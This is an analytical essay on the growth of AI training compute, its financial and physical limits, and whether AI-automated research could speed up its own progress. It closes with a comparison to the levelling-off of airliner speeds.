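At their recent rate of improvement, AI chips deliver about seven times as much computation per dollar after five years. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, grows about 3,000-fold in five years at its rate since 2020. Bigger budgets account for most of the difference.

### Where the growth comes from

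The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, a July 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies rarely publish these figures, so there have probably been larger runs since.

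The computing used in a run equals the cost of the run multiplied by the operations that a dollar buys. It also equals the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run, so its growth can be split either way.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (since 2020) | 5 times | 5 months |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5 times | 7 months |
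| Operations per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Speed of each chip (since 2018) | 1.41 times | 2 years |
| Number of chips in a run (since 2018) | 1.69 times | 1.3 years |
| Length of a run (since 2018) | 1.53 times | 1.6 years |

The last three rows come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The figures in those rows multiply to only 3.6 because some models lack data for one or more of them.

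Round numbers show how little of the growth comes from better chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the remaining factor is:

4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9

Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.5 of that. The remaining factor of 1.9 has to come from buying more hardware, so spending on chips nearly doubles every year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, did a similar calculation over two years. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in that time, while Moore's law supplies a factor of two. That leaves a factor of eight, which means spending almost triples each year. Korinek did not separate out the length of runs, so his figure includes the effect of longer runs.

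The latest figures are also consistent. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in cost by the 1.49-fold growth in operations per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the total growth.

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth to run out. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish a long job sooner than a rival who started early. Epoch AI expects that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but the computing power they use for the largest runs already grows about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia computing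 grows 2.3-fold. If that power grew much faster than the stock, the largest runs would have to take a larger share of the stock every year.

Leading developers have some room to increase their share of the world's AI computing, since Epoch AI estimates that most of it does not go to them. But if the share used by a single run started at 1% and doubled every year, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

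### How long can spending keep doubling?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, nearly 80% more than the 2025 total of about $410 billion (Goldman, 2026). AI is the main reason for the increase, though some of it reflects more expensive memory chips, and some of the money goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

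If spending doubled every year from $700 billion in 2026, it would reach $11.2 trillion in 2030. That is roughly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year, and more than a third of everything it invests, including houses, roads and factories. If spending grew by 70% a year instead, it would pass $11 trillion in 2032, only two years later.

The companies' own income will stop covering their capital spending much earlier. Epoch AI compared capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle with the cash that their businesses generate. Spending had grown by about 70% a year and cash by about 23%, and the two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already exceeded its cash by June, while Microsoft's is on course to do so in about 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion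 to $1.2 billion in a year.

Companies can borrow the rest, and so far lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind new data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five sites. The chip designer Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

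Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but it depends on revenue. Anthropic's revenue had risen to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, which made the loans look safe. If AI revenue stopped growing, lenders would lose confidence just as suppliers like Broadcom had to pay for promises they had already made.

Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But these forecasts have recently been unreliable. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their estimate for 2026 spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion.

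### Power, chips, data and construction

Money can buy only what somebody has built. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow in 2030. The right-hand column shows when runs would reach that size if they kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (operations) | Date on the current trend |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | early 2029 |
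| Chip supply | 9 × 10^29 | early 2030 |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 | late 2030 |
| Delays in sending signals between chips | 3 × 10^31 | 2032 |

All four estimates are rough, but even large errors would change the dates only a little. If the power limit were ten times higher, runs would reach it less than a year and a half later.

**Power.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Those rates are 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, and the ratio between them, 1.4, matches the 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt. At the same pace, the record would pass 25 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than China's Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station, can produce. Developers can spread a training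 run over several sites, which reduces the load on each local grid but not the total power needed. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state.

**Chips.** Epoch AI found that the supply of AI chips in 2025 was limited by high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, and not by the processors themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

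**Data.** If developers follow the Chinchilla rule and increase model size and training data in equal proportion, the data grow as the square root of the compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute then requires 2.2 times as much text each year. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 40 trillion tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, enough to last until about 2028. Developers can also use images, video and text written by other models, or train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the table's date for data is later than the text supply alone would suggest.

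**Construction time.** Bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent a small number of chips almost at once and buy up to a billion dollars' worth in about six months. A large data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors usually want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the growth of investment. By this estimate, each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the wait. On the 2025 trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with these delays it would get one around 2035.

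Builders have sometimes beaten these times. xAI, for example, finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown has not yet shown in the leading developers' budgets. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, faster than the 2.2-fold in the original estimate. But delays are already affecting some plans. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity.

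### What a slowdown would do to AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing. Since both the horizon and the supply of computing have grown at steady rates, the model implies that:

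growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant and the growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute turns a fivefold yearly increase into a 2.2-fold one (the square root of five). The horizon would then take fourteen months to double instead of seven.

They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The horizon rose with compute in an almost straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, which could mean that extra compute eventually extends the horizon by less.

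The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then be able to complete month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown starts.

The model treats computing as the only input to research on algorithms. It therefore excludes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. If AI systems doing research could replace some of the experiments, the delays would be shorter.

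### What the growth has bought

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. In its basic form, it predicts a model's score on a test like this:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all these numbers together lets us compare models that took different tests and keep using the same scale after the old tests become too easy.

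The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. It beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

A steady rise in the index produces uneven gains in test scores. On a test with a = 0.1, for example, each year's 14-point rise multiplies the odds of success by about four. A model that scores 50% would gain 30 percentage points in the first year, reaching 80%, but only about four in the third, going from 94% to 98%.

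The value of those last four points depends on the job. If a task has 20 steps and the AI must get them all right, it succeeds 36% of the time when it gets 95% of steps right, 82% at 99% and 98% at 99.9%. A company may have no use for the AI until it reaches 99.9%, and then use it everywhere. Usefulness can therefore stay flat for years or jump while the index rises smoothly.

METR's measurements have a more immediate problem, because the tasks are almost too easy for the newest AI systems. The most recent model on METR's list, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was added in May 2026, when METR began to warn about measurements above 16 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If Mythos had a horizon of about 16 hours, the horizon doubled roughly every three months in between. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them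 take a person eight hours or more.

*METR Time Horizons* also puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, takes up a large share of training compute. Until then, developers can increase the compute for reinforcement learning much faster than total training compute. A commenter on the essay pointed out that some of the recent speedup may be measurement noise.

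Even an AI with a long horizon can't be trusted with every shorter task. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the times were skilled contractors who didn't know the project. AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

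Epoch AI saw a similar gap when it gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

### A bridge to new methods, or a single burst?

Spending may only need to sustain the trend until someone finds the next large improvement. The best example so far is reasoning, which more than doubled the yearly gain in the index while training compute kept growing at about the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of each year's growth in raw compute by three, and that improvements after basic training multiply it by three again. With all three combined, AI progresses as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year.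 By this estimate, raw compute accounts for less than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

However, the software gains depend partly on the spending. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and researchers need computing to test new ideas. Reasoning also requires extra computing, both for reinforcement learning and for every answer. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI warned that limits on scaling up reasoning training could soon slow the exceptional gains of 2024 and 2025.

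Less hopefully, a single burst of spending may have hidden slow progress in chips. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's computing for research and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. Under their model, if OpenAI's spending levelled off, the horizon would lengthen only as fast as chips improve, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every seven months. The doubling would take even longer if chipmakers fell short of their recent pace.

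The second reading is more likely for the 2030s, since spending cannot double many more times. It is less certain for the next few years, because a new method could arrive before the money runs short. Even after a levelling-off, AI developers would have far more computing than they have now. If companies spent $1.1 trillion every year from 2027 and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the computing they bought in 2030 would be 3.3 times what they bought in 2027. If chip sales followed their current trend, it would be about 16 times.

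## Can AI speed up its own progress?

If spending on chips stops doubling, AI could still keep its pace by taking over the research that improves it. Hutter traces this idea to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and computers then take over the research behind it. The next doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the following doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years.

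This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but Bloom and his colleagues found that improving chips took more and more researchers. New chips also have to be made in a factory. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software, avoids this step because better software runs on existing chips.

### A simple model

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Then:

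growth rate of S = R^a / S^b

The parameter a measures the returns to research. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, a is lower. The parameter b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same researchers make half the percentage progress once software is twice as good.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes:

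growth rate of S = S^(a − b)

Growth speeds up if a is greater than b and fades if a is smaller. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both cases with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers instead of one. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the fading case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

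| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading | Months | Papers needed, accelerating | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Both cases have a = 1, with b about 1.6 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Ideas get harder to find in both, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinity after eight months, as Stine's speed curve did in 1982, so something has to stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this but says there is a lot of room for progress first, since language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

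A feedback loop that is slowing down can still produce fast progress for a while. Forethought considers a case where a/b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

Most inventions that help researchers don't speed up their own improvement enough to sustain a feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which began saving researchers trips to the library in 1959. It must also have helped Xerox's engineers design the next copier, but so slightly that the loop died out almost at once.

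### Estimates of a/b

When software improves at a steady rate, R^a must be growing exactly as fast as S^b. That makes it possible to estimate the ratio from past data:

a/b = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07. The same calculation gives about 5 for chips, whose transistor counts doubled every two years while the number of researchers doubled every ten. Even so, progress in chips did not speed itself up, because chips don't do research.

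These estimates come from Tadepalli's comparison and from Forethought:

| Field | a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming (a type of planning problem) | 1.1 | none given |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | none given |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
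| SAT programs | 3.5 | none given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The measure of research effort is also crude. Tadepalli, for example, uses growth in total staff, which includes salespeople. Researchers also had more computing power every year, so an estimate that counts only people overstates how much of the progress came from them. The estimates could also be too low, because they mostly measure efficiency, and Forethought thinks new abilities have mattered more.

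MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from estimates like these that the chance of acceleration is roughly even. Tadepalli reaches a similar figure with a model in which AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and take over new ones fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow progress. He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over new tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work people still do. That figure depends on METR's mostly software tasks being representative of AI research.

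Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. AI took over new tasks fast enough in 85% of them and became efficient fast enough in 56%. Both happened in 49%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of acceleration, and it doesn't independently confirm MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, since both draw on much the same research. The simulations also leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

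### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it does not provide more chips for testing their ideas, and those tests take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of released models.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing contributes about two-thirds of research effort and people about one-third. In the simplest formula with those shares:

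R = computing^(2/3) × researchers^(1/3)

If the amount of computing is fixed, eight times as many AI researchers only double R. The loop then accelerates only if a/b is more than 3, which is true only of SAT programs among the fields in the table. From Ho and Whitfill's own growth figures, a/b is about 1, so the loop would fade.

The formula is based on a particular assumption about how well researchers can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for missing chips,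 but if it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are.

The first estimate of σ was 2.6, which favours the loop. A second estimate counted experiments nearly as large as the best current model, since tests on small models may not be informative enough. By that measure σ was about zero, so extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing. Computing had become cheaper, but the best models had grown so quickly that a full-size experiment had become more expensive.

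The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong.

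Forethought replies to the hardware objection that better algorithms have always reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It adds that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and run more of them on small models. These replies work well for small refinements but are weaker for a change like the transformer, whose advantage hardly showed in small models. More efficient algorithms also don't increase the number of full-size experiments, because developers use the efficiency gains to make the full-size model more powerful.

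In practice the number of chips would grow, because better AI would bring in money to buy more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include this second loop in their model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but expect it to be slower.

### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is the part of AI research that AI has changed most, and studies of other companies show how much of such a gain reaches the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests the extra changes were not simply worse, though developers may also have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

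Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on software output as well as on coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity in their data by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, which explains why extra processor cores help less than expected, also gives a rough idea of why faster coding speeds up the whole process by much less. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, coding must have taken up about 36% of the time. The rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only 56% unless the other steps sped up too.

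People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI systems have improved greatly since then. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, but this is again their own estimate.

### What the laboratories report

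Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed account from inside an AI company. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the typical respondent said AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

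Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

Claude has also run a whole research project, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

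Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with researchers. Anthropic expects human review to become the next bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

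OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share. The growth shows that OpenAI finds these systems valuable, but it also means research effort is rising much faster than staff numbers. Unless progress has sped up to match, the next estimates of a/b will be lower.

AI helps with hardware as well, though on a smaller scale. Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange the parts of several generations of its TPU chips, although outside researchers dispute whether it does better than ordinary design software. Another Google system, AlphaEvolve, sped up one important operation in the training of Gemini models by 23%, but Whitfill and Wu note that this cut training time by only 1%, because the operation was a small part of the total. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit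 for a future TPU, but none of these improvements shortens the years it takes to build a chip factory.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help for progress to speed up without more people or chips. Software efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so they estimate that multiplying effort by some factor multiplies efficiency by about the same factor (a/b is about 1). Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by roughly 15% per point.

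The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Anthropic's best generally available model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. At 15% a point, their productivity would have risen roughly tenfold. The fourfold estimate is itself probably too high, and it covers only people's work, not the experiments.

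But 9% is an average, and the effect is growing. Code output per engineer at Anthropic rose fastest in 2026, when its models began to work alone for longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration but could do so soon.

Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025 METR asked whether effective computing, which combines chips and better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The typical AI expert gave this a 20% chance, and the typical forecaster with a strong record gave it 8%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, progress might not accelerate, because each improvement could be harder to make than the last.

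Mathematics shows how fast AI can do research when it doesn't have to wait for anything else. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A computer can check a proof at once, without experiments, customers or human approval. Some research on AI itself, such as making a program run faster, is almost as easy to check. But a new design for language models may need months of training before anyone knows whether it is better.

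Cunningham and colleagues think that AI is likely to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing in that step, training would still need half as much computing as before, and progress would slow until AI learned to improve the other step. Some steps also have little room for improvement, such as tuning a program that already runs close to its chip's theoretical maximum speed.

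## Is computing now where aviation was in 1970?

Airliners stopped getting faster while engineers still had plenty of ideas for speeding them up. In *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), a published talk to web designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that computing had reached the same stage. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look "recognizably the same" as it did then.

### The engineer of 1965

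Cegłowski imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 who was born around the time of the first powered flights. In that engineer's lifetime, airliner speeds had risen from 170 kilometres an hour to nearly 1,000. The American Valkyrie bomber reached three times the speed of sound that year. Boeing's top engineers were working on the supersonic 2707, while its second team built the 747 as a stopgap. Boeing expected the 747 to end up carrying freight, so it gave the plane its hump to make cargo easier to load. Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon had more than 90,000 names.

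The engineer therefore had a long trend to extend and working prototypes of the next step. Cegłowski gives three reasons why airliner speeds levelled off. Each gain in speed cost more than the last, supersonic flight had side effects that the industry had not expected people to mind, and the existing aircraft were good enough, since few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

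He saw the same signs in computing. Heat had stopped the rise in clock speeds, and putting everything online had caused social harms. The most telling sign was that buyers were moving from desktops to slower laptops and phones because they preferred a light device with a long battery life. His argument doesn't depend on Moore's law ending, since engineers could build faster airliners after 1970 too, but hardly any airline wanted them.

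### The claims twelve years later

Some of the specific claims in the Idle Words talk have held up well:

| Claim in 2014 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Clock speeds had stopped rising quickly | Held: Intel's fastest desktop chip went from 4.4 gigahertz in 2014 to 6.2 in 2024 |
| Phones and laptops were good enough | Held: yearly sales of phones and PCs are below their peaks |
| Flash storage gave up capacity for speed | Partly held: many laptops still have a terabyte or less, but the largest flash drives now hold more than any hard disk |
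| The ability to move data did not grow exponentially | Failed: typical American home download speeds rose roughly tenfold by 2025 |
| AI progress was "slow and linear" | Failed: METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months in 2019–2025 |
| The internet of 2060 will look much the same | Too early to tell |

Cegłowski also thought that Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor if enough people wanted one, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner. He was almost certainly wrong, since even enthusiasts who cool their chips with liquid helium have only just passed 9 gigahertz. Airliner speeds levelled off because of cost, but clock speeds levelled off because of physical limits, while buyers still wanted faster chips.

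He was most wrong about AI. He judged the field by its attempts to simulate brains, the best of which was a partial simulation of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers still can't simulate that worm faithfully. But AlexNet had shown two years earlier that neural networks could learn from data without copying a real brain, and most later progress came from that approach.

### Does each gain cost more than the last?

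Flying faster than sound more than doubles an airliner's drag for its weight, so each seat costs more on every flight. Each new generation of chips, by contrast, takes more researchers and a more expensive factory, but each calculation has so far cost the buyer less and used less electricity. A chipmaker can also spread the higher development cost over millions of sales, whereas Concorde's makers had only 14 aircraft to spread theirs over.

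Training AI models looks more like aviation. The AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, applies Cegłowski's parable to them and asks when the improvement will stop justifying the cost. He puts the growth in training costs at about fivefold a year. That is Epoch AI's figure for computation, while the cost in money has grown about 3.5-fold. Over the same year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points, so each doubling of the budget has come with this many points:

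14 ÷ log₂(3.5) ≈ 7.7

Raffel cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. Four more doublings would raise that to $160 billion and, at 7.7 points per doubling, add about 31 points, a little over two years of progress at the recent rate. Extra money alone would add fewer points, because the 7.7 figure also includes the effect of better chips and methods.

But training is a development cost, which a company can spread over a billion users as easily as over a million. The computing needed for each answer is the equivalent of Concorde's fuel. Reasoning models have made hard questions more expensive to answer, but the cost of an answer of any given quality keeps falling.

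### When is a computer good enough?

Buyers stopped seeking faster devices. Smartphone shipments fell from about 1.47 billion in 2016 to 1.24 billion in 2024, and PC shipments fell from about 350 million in 2011 to 260 million in 2024.

AI then created new demand for computing. In 2019 phones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and processors for servers and PCs, brought in about 30%. On TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), the company's finance chief said high-performance computing's share was 57%. A year later, demand for AI brought the company a record quarterly profit, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

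AI could become good enough too. Raffel doubts that someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small visual bug in an app. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

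The economist Dean Baker (2026) quantifies the same doubt in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*. He assumes that most users will settle for cheap models, which cost 50 cents per million tokens, and that a million tokens covers about 75 twenty-page papers. He thinks the AI giants need to earn at least $1 trillion a year, which would require selling the equivalent of 150 trillion papers each year.

No household wants that many papers, but AI agents can use large amounts of text. Anthropic's model wrote about 14 million tokens, the equivalent of about a thousand of Baker's papers, to find the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. At his price, those tokens would have cost $7. The companies' income will therefore depend much more on what they can charge for difficult work than on how many words they sell.

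Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* quotes people on both sides of whether users will settle for less capable models. The analyst Max Weinbach says that small models break down on demanding programming tasks, and that almost every user will pay $20 a month for answers that are nearly always right the first time. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, says nobody needs a Nobel scientist's intelligence to appeal a parking ticket. But he also expects that people who get into the habit of using cheap AI will eventually want the best models.

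A faster aircraft can save a passenger at most the length of the flight. In *We need to go beyond the web*, a 2015 reply to Cegłowski, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire says that his trips to Europe take seven hours in the air, after about two hours getting to the airport and waiting there. Doubling the aircraft's speed would cut the total from nine hours to five and a half, and even an infinitely fast aircraft would leave the two hours on the ground. A better model can likewise improve a taco recipe only so much, but it can also do work that a weaker one could not do at all. Lemire agreed that most people had enough processing speed, but thought that medicine and schooling needed far better technology.

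### Sonic booms and data centres

The side effects Cegłowski had in mind were mostly social, such as companies collecting private data. The strongest opposition has instead been to data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them, and the industry lost 40. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens initiated more than half of the measures and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

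In an exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In the Oklahoma City experiment, only about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the sonic booms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to oppose a building in advance than to call a noise unbearable, but opposition to data centres is clearly broad.

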